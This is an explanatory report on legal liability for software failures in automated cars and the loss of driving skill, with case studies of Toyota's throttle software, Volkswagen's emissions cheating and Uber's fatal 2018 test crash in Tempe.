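# Liability for software failures in autonomous vehicles and the loss of driving skill: open questions for regulation

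## How automated cars fail and how the law assigns responsibility

An automated car is a road vehicle whose software does some or all of the driving, which includes steering, braking, accelerating and watching for other traffic. Models differ considerably in how much they leave to the human. When the software errs and someone is injured, a court or an insurer has to decide who pays, and occasionally a prosecutor has to decide whom to charge. The answer depends heavily on what the human was supposed to be doing at the moment of the crash. Over time, people who let a car drive for them also get less practice at driving, yet the rules in several countries still depend on them to take over when the software reaches its limits.

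### What the human must do at each level

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, according to how the human and the software share the driving.

| Level | What the software does while switched on | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|
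| 0 | At most warns, or steps in for a moment, as automatic emergency braking does | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Do the rest of the driving and watch the road throughout |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road throughout and step in at once when necessary |
| 3 | Does the whole driving task under set conditions | Stay ready to drive again on request, or after an obvious vehicle fault |
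| 4 | Does the whole task under set conditions and reaches a safe stop unaided | Nothing; the human is a passenger |
| 5 | Does the same wherever a human driver could manage | Nothing |

The important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. From Level 3 upwards, the hardware and software together form an automated driving system, which does all the driving while it is on. The person in a Level 2 car is still driving it, even though the car can look identical to a Level 3 car from outside.

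An automation level applies to the feature in use, not the whole car, so one vehicle may run at Level 2 on an open motorway and at Level 3 in a traffic jam. The level describes the role the design gives the human, regardless of what the human does. SAE International points out that someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, though a neglectful one. The manufacturer picks the level for each feature, which is a little awkward because picking Level 2 means there is a human driver who may be held responsible for any crash. SAE calls its levels "technical rather than legal", and courts do not have to follow them.

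International vehicle rules distinguish driver assistance from automated driving. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers only driver assistance. In June 2026 the UN's world forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. These require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human and to record safety data for later inspection, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026) further distinguishes features that need a human in reserve from those that do not. A feature that needs a human must check that the person is ready before handing over control, and must bring the car to a safe state by itself if nobody responds. A United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July sent governments one of the package's two parts, a regulation for approving vehicles across borders,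 which will not apply to states that give notice of their disagreement.

These safety rules leave open who pays after a crash. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international federation of motoring clubs (FIA), argues that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving.

Every system from Level 1 to Level 4 has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is designed to handle. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 motorway feature that needs visible lane lines. It can handle a short stretch of faded lines by using a digital map or following the car ahead. If the lines stay hidden for longer, it issues a takeover request, the signal that the human must resume driving. (The SAE term is "request to intervene", and the term in British law is "transition demand".) The person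 who receives this request is the fallback driver, who need not watch the road but must drive again when asked.

Two details of SAE's scheme make the fallback driver's role harder than it sounds. The driver must respond to an obvious breakdown, such as a burst tyre dragging the car sideways, even without a request from the system. SAE also doesn't specify how long a handover should last, saying only that the system switches off "an appropriate time after" its request. If that time is very short, the driver may take over too late for either the driver or the system to avoid a crash.

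### How the software goes wrong

Here, a bug is any error in a vehicle's code, trained model, data or specification that makes the vehicle act wrongly. Failures come in several kinds, the last of which can cause a crash even when the driving software works.

- Coding error: a routine reads a speed in miles per hour as kilometres per hour, and the car brakes too late.
- Misperception by a trained model: an image-recognition network takes a pedestrian in a dark raincoat for part of a hedge.
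- Gap in the specification: a driverless taxi detects floodwater, slows down and drives in.
- Faulty update: new software sent to cars overnight makes them brake for obstacles that do not exist.
- Misleading interface: two dashboard icons look nearly alike, and a driver lets go of the wheel believing that the steering function is on.

On 23 October 2021, Tesla released a software update that could break the link between two onboard chips when a car woke from standby, according to *Nearly 12,000 Tesla vehicles recalled in the US over faulty driverless software*, published by the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET). *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), held by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, lists the effects as false collision warnings or unwanted emergency braking. A later version of the report records that the next release restored the link. The fault was a coding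 error, and the update introduced it into cars that had left the factory without it, which matters for any legal test that judges a product as it stood on the day of sale.

On 20 April 2026, an empty car run by Waymo, the driverless taxi company, entered a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. The recall that followed covers 3,791 driving systems (NHTSA, 2026). According to the recall documents quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a lane that could be impassable. The car apparently detected the water but lacked an adequate rule for stopping. That would make the failure a specification gap, but this is a best guess, because a poor estimate of the water's depth would look much the same from outside.

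In another Tesla recall, the specification was complete but bad, and the software did what its programmers intended. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* describes a function that, under certain conditions, let cars pass through all-way stop junctions without coming to a complete stop.

Trained models are the hardest case because they can produce a wrong output even when no line of code is faulty. A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions. Programmers write the code that runs the chain, but the numbers it multiplies by, called weights, come from training. An algorithm runs labelled pictures through the network and adjusts the weights, often millions of them, to reduce the error. Suppose the network scores each object from 0 to 1 for "pedestrian", and the car brakes at 0.5 or above. On a wet evening, a real pedestrian scores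 0.46 and the car drives on, even though the code ran as written. Nobody can point to one bad weight either, since the same weights produce thousands of correct answers. The cause may be a training set with too few pictures of wet evenings. Engineers can add pictures and retrain, but retraining shifts many weights at once and can make the network worse at something else.

Safety engineers distinguish functional safety, which deals with hazards from malfunctioning electronics, from "safety of the intended functionality", which deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction (Mohan, 2018, *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms*). Someone suing over the second kind of hazard will gain little by searching for a faulty line of code. The company's training data, test results and rejected alternatives are more useful evidence.

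### The legal routes

An injured person can usually choose among several routes. The names below are American, though many other legal systems have close equivalents.

Negligence is the oldest of the legal grounds for these claims. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the harm. Courts are used to applying this test to a driver who was looking at a phone. A claim against a company requires proof of careless design, testing or supervision. An early suit, *Nilsson v. General Motors*, went further. A motorcyclist alleged that a Chevrolet Bolt in self-driving mode had moved into the motorcyclist's lane, and that the car itself had breached a duty to obey the traffic rules. The parties settled, so no court ruled on whether a car can be negligent.

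Under strict product liability, a producer must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The claimant still has to prove one of three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the producer's own design, such as a badly soldered sensor or a corrupted copy of the software in a single car. A design defect is a flaw that every unit shares. Failure to warn means that the producer gave inadequate instructions or did not disclose a risk. Most bugs look like design defects because every car running the same release has them. A misleading dashboard could count as a design defect, a failure to warn or both. Whether software on its own is a "product" has been disputed in America, but the European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly says that it is.

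American courts have two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. This test works tolerably well for a car that brakes hard on an empty road, but less well for the pedestrian the network scored at 0.46, because ordinary consumers have no settled idea of how well a network should detect pedestrians at dusk.

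The risk-utility test compares the car's design with a feasible alternative. Suppose a manufacturer sells 100,000 cars, and adding a second sensor to each, at $150 per car or $15 million in total, would have prevented crashes costing $40 million. The design without the sensor fails the test. But if the sensor would also have caused enough false braking to add $30 million in rear-end collisions, the original design passes. For a trained model, the alternative might be a braking threshold of 0.4 instead of 0.5, which would have saved a pedestrian but also made the car brake for more shadows. Claimants need expensive experts to prove such a trade-off.

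The legal scholars Gary Marchant and Rachel Lindor have argued that this test could stop a technology that is safer overall. The worst crashes will be the ones that the manufacturer did not foresee, and after a crash the missing fix nearly always looks cheap. The worry is fair, but liability also gives manufacturers a reason to look for unforeseen cases before they cause crashes. Manufacturers can also defend themselves by arguing that the user misused the product, that no safer design existed at the time, or that someone else shares the fault.

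Some people are legally liable for another person's driving. An employer is liable for an employee's negligence at work, and in some American states, including New York, a car's owner is liable for the negligence of anyone who drives it with permission. Both rules require a negligent driver. If the software was driving, there may not be one, and the claimant must then show that the owner was personally careless, for example by neglecting maintenance.

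Compulsory insurance gets money to victims faster. The insurer pays up to the policy limit and can then try to recover the money from whoever was to blame. If the law makes the insurer pay whenever a self-driving car causes a crash, the victim doesn't have to prove that the software was faulty. That dispute is left to the insurer and the company it blames, which can both afford to litigate it.

In a criminal case, the state must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and for serious offences it usually has to show more than ordinary carelessness, such as recklessness or gross negligence. This is difficult with software bugs because a fatal error may result from small, forgivable decisions by dozens of people, none of whom did anything that deserves prison.

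One crash can lead to claims against the person in the driving seat, the owner, an employer, the fleet operator that runs a driverless service, the car's manufacturer, the supplier of the software or sensors, and in principle the individual engineer who wrote or approved the code. Claimants rarely sue the engineer, because the company has more money. Volvo has pledged to accept full responsibility for collisions that its self-driving technology causes.

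### Dividing the bill

When several parties are at fault, most American states divide the loss by percentage, a method called comparative fault:

a party's share = damages × its percentage of fault

Suppose a car with driver assistance hits a pedestrian, causing $2,000,000 in damages. The jury puts 50% of the fault on the driver for not watching, 40% on the manufacturer for a design defect and 10% on the pedestrian for crossing against the light. The driver owes $1,000,000, the manufacturer owes $800,000 and the pedestrian bears the remaining $200,000. A Florida jury similarly divided fault between a driver and the manufacturer in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

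Now suppose that the driver has $100,000 of insurance and no other assets. If each defendant owes only its own share, the pedestrian collects $900,000. Under joint liability, the pedestrian can demand the full $1,800,000 from the manufacturer, which may then pursue the driver for $1,000,000 but will recover only $100,000. The manufacturer ends up paying $1,700,000 instead of $800,000, although its share of the fault is the same. Some states have abolished joint liability, and others keep it only for defendants above a certain percentage of fault. Many states also bar recovery once the claimant's own fault reaches about half, and a handful bar it for any fault at all.

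### Lost skill and lost attention

Deskilling is the lasting loss of an ability, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the task. For example, a new driver may never learn to merge in heavy rain if the car has always done it.

Deskilling differs from being out of the loop, the temporary state of a person who has stopped following what an automated system is doing. SAE International's two separate requirements for a fallback driver match this distinction. The driver must be "properly qualified and able to operate the vehicle" and must also be receptive, meaning able to turn attention reliably to a signal, as people notice a fire alarm they were not listening for. A driver asleep at the wheel is not receptive. A driver who is awake and immediately notices a request to take over may still handle the car badly after three years of hardly steering it.

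A louder alarm or a camera that tracks the driver's eyes can help with inattention within seconds, but lost skill comes back only with practice. Researchers can roughly distinguish the two problems by giving drivers ample warning and a clear view of the road before they take over. Mistakes that persist under those conditions are hard to attribute to inattention.

If an automated car crashes after issuing a takeover request, the liability of other parties depends partly on whether the fallback driver should have prevented the crash. A driver who has lost skill through lack of practice may be unable to prevent it, and the system that issued the request may have caused that lack of practice.

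## Toyota's throttle software: proving a bug and the liability of engineers

In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in Oklahoma when she lost control of the throttle of her 2005 Toyota Camry. She pulled the parking brake, and the rear tyres left skid marks on the exit ramp, but the car crossed the road at the bottom and hit an embankment, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy sharply critical of Toyota. The crash injured Bookout and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz.

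Bookout was driving the car herself, but only software connected her accelerator pedal to the engine, so the central problem in *Bookout v. Toyota* was how to prove that code caused a crash. The same problem arises with automated cars. The claimants' main software witness later wrote that this was the first trial in which a jury heard about defects in Toyota's software (Barr, 2013, *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration*).

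### How a dead task could hold the throttle open

The throttle is a valve that lets air into the engine, and opening it wider produces more power. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) explains that Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the valve in the 2002 Camry. In the new design, sensors measure the pedal's position, and a computer uses the reading to control a motor that moves the valve.

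The witness, Michael Barr, specialises in embedded software, the programs that run inside products such as pacemakers and cars. *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, his slides for the jury, described 24 small programs, called tasks, that all had to keep running on the car's main processor. One of them, known at trial as Task X because its real name was confidential, calculated how far the throttle should open and wrote the answer into memory every eight milliseconds. Another task read that number and drove the throttle motor.

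Suppose a single bit flips in the data the operating system uses to track its tasks. Task X stops running, but the motor task keeps reading the last number in memory. If that number was 20%, the throttle stays 20% open whatever the driver does with the accelerator. If the same corruption changes the number to 50%, the throttle opens to 50%. In one test, a Camry with a set speed of 68 mph passed 90 mph after the task stopped, and no protection acted for 30 seconds.

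Toyota had built in four layers of protection, and Barr described a gap in each.

| Protection | Purpose | Gap, according to Barr |
|---|---|---|
| Second copies of important numbers | Expose a corrupted value | Toyota made no second copy of the throttle command or of the operating system's own data |
| Fail-safe modes | Limit or stop the engine after a fault | All five ran inside Task X and died with it |
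| Watchdog timer | Restart the computer if the software stops checking in | The check-in continued after most tasks had died |
| Separate monitor chip | Check the main processor from outside | If the driver was already braking when Task X died, the chip acted only after the driver's foot came fully off the brake |

The last gap is the nastiest, because few people would think to release the brake in a car that is running away.

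Barr also proposed having the monitor chip restart the main processor whenever the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. He estimated that this would have cost nothing per car, since the chip had spare capacity and already received the necessary signals. A manufacturer would find it hard to justify leaving out a free fix under the risk-utility test.

One possible cause of a flipped bit was an overflow of the stack, a block of 4,096 bytes that running functions use as scratch space. When functions need more than that, they overwrite neighbouring data. Toyota had told NASA that the software never used more than 41% of the stack. Barr calculated a maximum of 94%, not counting functions that call themselves, whose stack use is hard to predict.

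### What NASA had and had not ruled out

NASA's engineers had already searched for a failure like this one. In 2010, after Toyota had recalled millions of cars for sticking pedals and floor mats that trapped the accelerator, Congress asked the road-safety regulator NHTSA to find out whether electronics could also be to blame. NHTSA brought in NASA, whose engineers examined more than 280,000 lines of code over ten months. They described almost exactly Barr's scenario, a malfunction in the main processor that opens the throttle without the monitor detecting it, but found no path through the code that led to it.

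Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood said in a release first issued in February 2011 that there was "no electronic-based cause" for high-speed unintended acceleration in Toyotas (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2019). NASA's engineers reached a weaker conclusion, writing that no reasonable amount of testing could prove such a system free of errors and that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system".

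NASA had also assumed that the main processor's memory had hardware to catch flipped bits, as Toyota had told it in an email. Barr testified that the 2005 Camry had no such hardware. NASA never received the monitor chip's code. Toyota didn't have a copy, because its supplier Denso had written it.

Some of NASA's evidence still counts against the software theory. Complaints did not rise across all of Toyota's models when the electronic throttle was introduced, but they did rise with publicity. Drivers also sometimes press the wrong pedal, although NASA could not estimate how often. Complaints are rare, at roughly one per 100,000 vehicles a year, so a very rare bug could go unnoticed in the data, though a common one probably could not.

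### The verdict and what it settled

On 24 October 2013, the jury awarded $1.5 million each to Bookout and Schwarz's family, as KGOU's *Punitive Settlement Reached In Oklahoma Toyota Case* (2013) reported. On the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Verdict Form* for Bookout's claims, the jurors found for her on product liability and for Toyota on deceit. They also found that Toyota had acted in reckless disregard of her rights, but without malice.

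That finding allowed the jury to consider punitive damages, which the law capped at $3 million, according to the Press Herald. Toyota reached a confidential settlement the next day, before the jurors could decide on punitive damages. A spokeswoman said the company strongly disagreed with the verdict (Dye (2013), in *Toyota Settles Acceleration Case After $3M Verdict*).

The case resolved less than its fame suggests, because the verdict form gave no reasons and the parties settled before an appeal court could review it. Bookout's lawyer Graham Esdale partly credited the skid marks, which showed that she had been braking. A jury could find that persuasive without understanding the software evidence.

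Barr had shown that Task X could stop running in a Camry, but he had no record of this happening in Bookout's, because restarting the car cleared the fault and Toyota's software did not log it. With the throttle closed, the car should have stopped in a shorter distance. According to testimony, the driver was alert and had used the brakes. Photographs showed no floor mat trapping the pedal, and inspections found no mechanical fault. By elimination, Barr concluded that the failure of Task X was "more likely than not" the cause. That meets the standard of proof in a civil court but would be much too weak for a criminal conviction.

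### What a claimant has to prove

A claimant needs access to the code and logs, an expert who can interpret them, proof of a defect, and proof that the defect caused the injury. A case can fail if any one of these is missing.

Getting access to the evidence is expensive because the manufacturer holds nearly all of it. Toyota kept its code in a guarded room, where visitors could not bring paper in or out, or wear belts or watches. Barr led a team of seven engineers, spent about 18 months with the code and wrote a report of more than 800 pages. If all seven had worked full time at an assumed $200,000 a year each, their work would have cost $2.1 million, against a verdict of $3 million. The work made financial sense because the cost could be shared among more than 500 people who had brought individual cases against Toyota. Someone suing over a one-off crash would have to cover it alone.

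A recent case in New York failed on the second requirement. In March 2022, Robyn Wilson-Wolf crashed a Tesla Model 3 on a snowy, icy motorway. She said the touchscreen had frozen and gone black, leaving her without wipers, turn signals, alerts or a speed display. Tesla's representative checked the car's data and found no sign of a frozen screen. Wilson-Wolf replied that the logs do not record every malfunction and that resets before the crash might have erased the evidence, according to Insurance Journal's *Driver Fails to Back Up Claim That Tesla Touchscreen Defect Caused Accident* (2026).

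That reply is not absurd, since Barr had said much the same about Toyota's software. But Barr could support his claim with source code and tests on real cars, while Wilson-Wolf had no expert. On 12 January 2026, Judge Nelson Román ruled for Tesla without a trial (Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Defeats Suit Alleging Frozen Touch Screen Caused Accident* (2026)). He held that these questions were "beyond the understanding of an ordinary juror" and refused to order Tesla to hand over more evidence.

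Even with an expert, Wilson-Wolf's claim might have failed, because she would have needed to show that losing the screen, rather than the ice, caused the crash. She accepted that the steering, brakes and accelerator still worked, and the police report recorded that the car had hydroplaned.

The claimant does not always have to identify the exact bug. In a federal case over another 2005 Camry, *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices*, Judge Selna (2013) acknowledged that no single expert had traced an identified defect all the way to the crash, but he let the design-defect claim continue because the law did not require proof of a specific defect. This rule is sensible for a product that keeps no record of its failures, since a manufacturer could otherwise protect itself by logging less.

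The same judge excluded testimony about a particular "full-throttle bug" because the experts could have tested for it and had not, according to a summary by the legal research service Midpage. He also struck out a report by an expert who claimed to have found a bug that was responsible, because the report arrived four months late (OC Weekly).

Barr counted 81,514 breaches of the motor industry's coding rules in the Camry's software. This is good evidence of a careless process, but such general evidence leaves the cause of any particular crash open. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who also testified for Bookout, cited a rule of thumb that 30 breaches go with about three minor bugs and one major one. Applied to Barr's count, this predicts around 2,700 major bugs, or one for every hundred lines of code, which is hard to believe of a car that nearly always worked.

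In the European Union, the new Product Liability Directive allows courts to presume a defect or a causal link in some of these situations.

### Proving a defect in a trained network

Much of Barr's method would not work on a neural network, because reviewers cannot read its weights the way they read ordinary code. In the previous section's example, a network scored a pedestrian at 0.46, and the car braked only at 0.5 or above.

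The pedestrian's experts would need the camera recording and the exact version of the weights that the car was using that evening. With both, they could run the scene again and reproduce the 0.46. This can make a network easier to investigate than Toyota's throttle, because a flipped bit disappears on restart, while a bad set of weights makes the same mistake again. However, the experts can do this only if the manufacturer kept the recording and that version of the weights, which it may have replaced several times since.

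One wrong score doesn't prove a defect, because every network makes mistakes. The experts would have to look for a pattern. Suppose they test the network on new pictures, and it misses 60 of 1,000 pedestrians on wet evenings but only 5 of 1,000 in daylight. This suggests that the training set had too few pictures of wet evenings. If a network with better training data misses only 15 of 1,000 on wet evenings and gets no worse at anything else, the experts have a feasible alternative design.

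The manufacturer's best reply is that the experts built their network with hindsight, training it on scenes like the crash until it passed. To answer this, the experts should use only data and methods available before the crash, and test the network on pictures they kept out of training.

Causation can then be calculated. A car travelling at 40 mph, with a half-second delay before firm braking (7 metres per second squared), needs about 32 metres to stop. If the better network would have recognised the pedestrian at 45 metres, the car would have stopped in time. If it would have recognised the pedestrian only at 20 metres, the car would still have hit them at about 29 mph, and the parties would then dispute how much less harm the slower impact would have caused.

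Claimants can avoid some of this by challenging the design around the network. The headings of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) show that the claimants' expert in *Benavides v. Tesla* criticised where the system could operate, how it monitored the driver and what warnings Tesla gave. This route is probably more practical for most people, because a jury does not need the network's weights explained to judge whether a car should have allowed hands-free driving on a certain road.

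### Why claimants sue the company and not the engineer

The verdict form in Bookout named two Toyota companies as defendants and no engineers. Claimants sue companies partly because companies can pay more in damages, but also because strict product liability applies to businesses that make or sell the product. A claimant suing an engineer would have to prove personal negligence, and even if that claim succeeded, the engineer's employer would usually be liable too.

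It is also hard to say which engineer to blame, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of many hands. In Barr's account, Toyota's staff put the throttle control and the fail-safes in the same task, and someone miscalculated the stack. Denso wrote the monitor chip's code, and Toyota did not review it. Managers ran a process with inadequate code reviews and no bug-tracking system. A careful person at any of these points might have prevented the failure, but each could reasonably have expected one of the other protections to work.

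The problem is harder in criminal law because prosecutors have to prove one person's state of mind. In 2014, Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to resolve a US criminal charge that it had misled the public about its floor-mat and sticking-pedal defects. Prosecutors did not charge any individuals, and the case concerned the company's statements, not its throttle code.

### Volkswagen: code that worked as intended

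Prosecutors did charge engineers at Volkswagen. Software in the company's diesel cars recognised an official emissions test from signals such as speed and the position of the steering wheel. It ran the exhaust controls in full during the test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

In 2017, an American judge sentenced James Liang, an engineer who had helped develop the software, to 40 months in prison. Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had misled regulators, received seven years. In May 2025, a German court convicted four more former managers and engineers of fraud and gave two of them prison sentences.

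The Volkswagen software did what its developers wanted, so it had no bug in the sense that matters here. Prosecutors had to show that people knew what the code was for and lied about it, not that anyone should have foreseen a rare failure. Internal messages and false statements to officials are good evidence of such knowledge and deceit. An engineer who miscalculates a program's stack usage leaves no such evidence, because there was no plan to hide.

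An engineer who finds a dangerous bug and says nothing, or who approves a release knowing that the tests failed, falls between the two. That could amount to recklessness, and personal liability seems most justified in such cases. A deliberate choice isn't enough by itself to justify it. Tesla's programmers, for example, meant their cars to roll through stop junctions, but the cars did so openly and behaved the same way for inspectors.

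### Should engineers have personal duties?

Two proposed reforms would put more liability on companies, and neither is mainly about individual engineers. *Products Liability for Software Defects in Driverless Cars* (Rustad, 2023) proposes strict liability for suppliers of defective vehicle software, who currently disclaim most liability in their contracts. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue the developers in federal court.

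Licensing is one way to create personal duties. A civil engineer who signs the drawings for a bridge can lose the right to practise if the work is incompetent, and so has a strong reason to refuse a manager's bad instruction. Software engineers mostly work without licences. American licensing boards introduced a professional exam for them in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Most states also exempt engineers who work for manufacturers, so the people who write throttle code might not have needed a licence even if the exam had been popular.

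Regulators could also hold a named person responsible. British banks must already say which senior manager is responsible for each major function, and regulators can fine or ban a manager who fails to take reasonable steps. A similar rule might have required a named Toyota executive to certify that someone had reviewed the monitor chip's code, and nobody at Toyota could have honestly certified that. The risk to an executive's own career may be a better incentive than a company fine, which comes out of shareholders' money.

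The main objection is that blame tends to fall on whoever is easiest to identify. Koua Fong Lee served two and a half years of an eight-year sentence after a fatal crash in a Camry, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *UK Tire Age Bills Moves Forward*. Lee said the brakes had failed to stop the car. In 2010, after Toyota's recalls had cast doubt on his guilt, a judge ordered a new trial and the prosecutor dropped the charges. Lee was a driver and the alleged defect was mechanical, but a junior programmer whose name is on the faulty line of code would be just as easy to blame.

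Personal liability could also make the software worse. Engineers who fear prosecution have reason to keep their doubts out of emails and bug reports, the records other engineers need to fix a fault and claimants need to prove one. In American aviation, by contrast, NASA runs a confidential reporting system for pilots, and the regulator generally waives penalties for those who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes.

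This objection applies strongly to punishing people for bugs, but much less to punishing them for lying about bugs or skipping a required safety review. A duty only to be honest and follow the required process, placed on a senior person who can delay a release, would keep most of the deterrent and give junior engineers little reason to hide their errors. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes roughly this approach, with offences for company managers relating to safety information.

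## Uber's fatal test drive in Tempe: the prosecuted safety driver

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The only person prosecutors eventually charged was Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, whom Uber paid to sit behind the wheel and take over if the software failed.

The fullest account of the crash is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB investigates crashes to prevent future ones and does not assign legal blame. Federal law bars its reports from evidence in civil claims for damages, so a jury in such a case would have needed other proof of the same facts.

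### The last six seconds

The car was driving itself at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit. It carried radars, cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Herzberg was crossing from the car's left, away from any crosswalk. The street lights were on, and nothing blocked the view.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
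| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
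| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, with no room left to steer around her; the software holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; an alarm sounds and the car plans a gentle slowdown |

The software used the labels to predict how objects would move. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. It also used an object's earlier positions, but it discarded these whenever the object's label changed.

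Uber's software repeatedly relabelled Herzberg and dropped her earlier positions, which left it with no movement to project. If a woman walks towards the car's lane at 1.4 metres per second, two readings half a second apart place her 0.7 metres further across, and a simple projection puts her in front of the car a few seconds later. If the software relabels her between the two readings and drops the first, it has only one position and can't make that projection.

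The software never labelled the victim a pedestrian, and even that label might not have been enough, because the software was not designed to allow for pedestrians intending to cross away from a crosswalk. It could sometimes predict a crossing from a steady track. Uber knew about the hazard, and its training course had safety drivers practise with motorised dummies that simulated jaywalkers. The wrong labels were misperceptions, but discarding the victim's earlier positions and failing to allow for jaywalkers were gaps in the specification.

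### Why the car did not brake

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. So they made the software wait one second whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt increase in braking. During that second, the software rechecked the hazard and the safety driver was expected to take over, but no alarm sounded when the wait began.

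If the car could still avoid the collision within its braking limits, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. If it could not, it sounded an alarm and slowed down gently, because it was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact.

Removing the one-second wait would not have helped much by itself, because Uber also limited how fast braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared each second. At that rate the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach maximum braking, and it had 1.2 seconds before impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds gives an impact at about 35 mph without the wait, instead of the actual 39. With the limit of 20 that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact would have been at about 23 mph, which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive.

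The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes were not designed to prioritise one system's commands over the other's if they conflicted. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path across the road. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, also drove a real car at a dummy with a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

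After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and left Volvo's system on. A workable, safer design therefore seems to have been available, although American courts often reject a later fix as proof of an earlier fault. Uber had not sold the car, so Herzberg's family would probably have had to argue negligence rather than strict product liability.

### What the safety driver was doing

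Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again with about one second left. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and braked 0.7 seconds after. Over the whole trip, she looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds, on an earlier lap of the route, along the same stretch of road as the crash.

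Records from a streaming service show that Vasquez's account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data show no interaction before the crash. Her lawyers later said that she had been reading a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. This claim was never tested at trial, but if it was true, she was neglecting the road to read work messages rather than to watch a show.

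The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The car reached the straight section of road 3.9 seconds before impact. A driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point could have stopped in time, and that is long enough for most people who are already watching the road.

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, questions whether anyone in Vasquez's position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. It classifies the car as Level 3, but the NTSB described the intended system as Level 4. Neither level describes her job very well. Unlike a Level 3 fallback driver, Vasquez had to watch constantly and step in without a takeover request. She had the duties of a Level 2 driver in a car that did much more of the driving than a Level 2 car does.

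### The causes the Board named

| Area | What the NTSB found | Place in its official statement of cause |
|---|---|---|
| The driver | Vasquez did not monitor the road because her phone distracted her | Probable cause |
| Company safety practice | Uber assessed risks poorly, supervised its drivers ineffectively and did too little about complacency | Contributing causes |
| State oversight | Arizona's transport department did not oversee testing sufficiently | Further contributing factor |
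| Software design | The system could not identify Herzberg or predict her path, and it held back emergency braking | Absent from the statement, but the findings say these limits increased or posed a safety risk |

The Board also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgement.

The Board left the software out of the official cause because it reasoned that a prototype will fail, so a company testing one on public roads must have other protections in place. Uber had removed several. In autumn 2017 it cut the number of employees in each car from two to one, partly so that it could run more cars. The second employee's job was to record the system's behaviour, but having a colleague in the next seat also discourages the driver from distractions such as watching television.

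Uber filmed its safety drivers but rarely checked the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them breaking its phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings, though she had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. The company had no safety division, and its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also served as safety manager.

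Arizona did not check any of this. It required no application to test a self-driving car with a person inside, so Uber submitted none. The state, too, was relying on the safety driver.

### Who answered in law

Aarian Marshall reported in WIRED that Uber settled with Herzberg's family just over a week after the crash, on terms that remain undisclosed. The settlement spared the family a long case against a rich defendant, but it also meant that no court would set a precedent on liability (Fortune, 2018).

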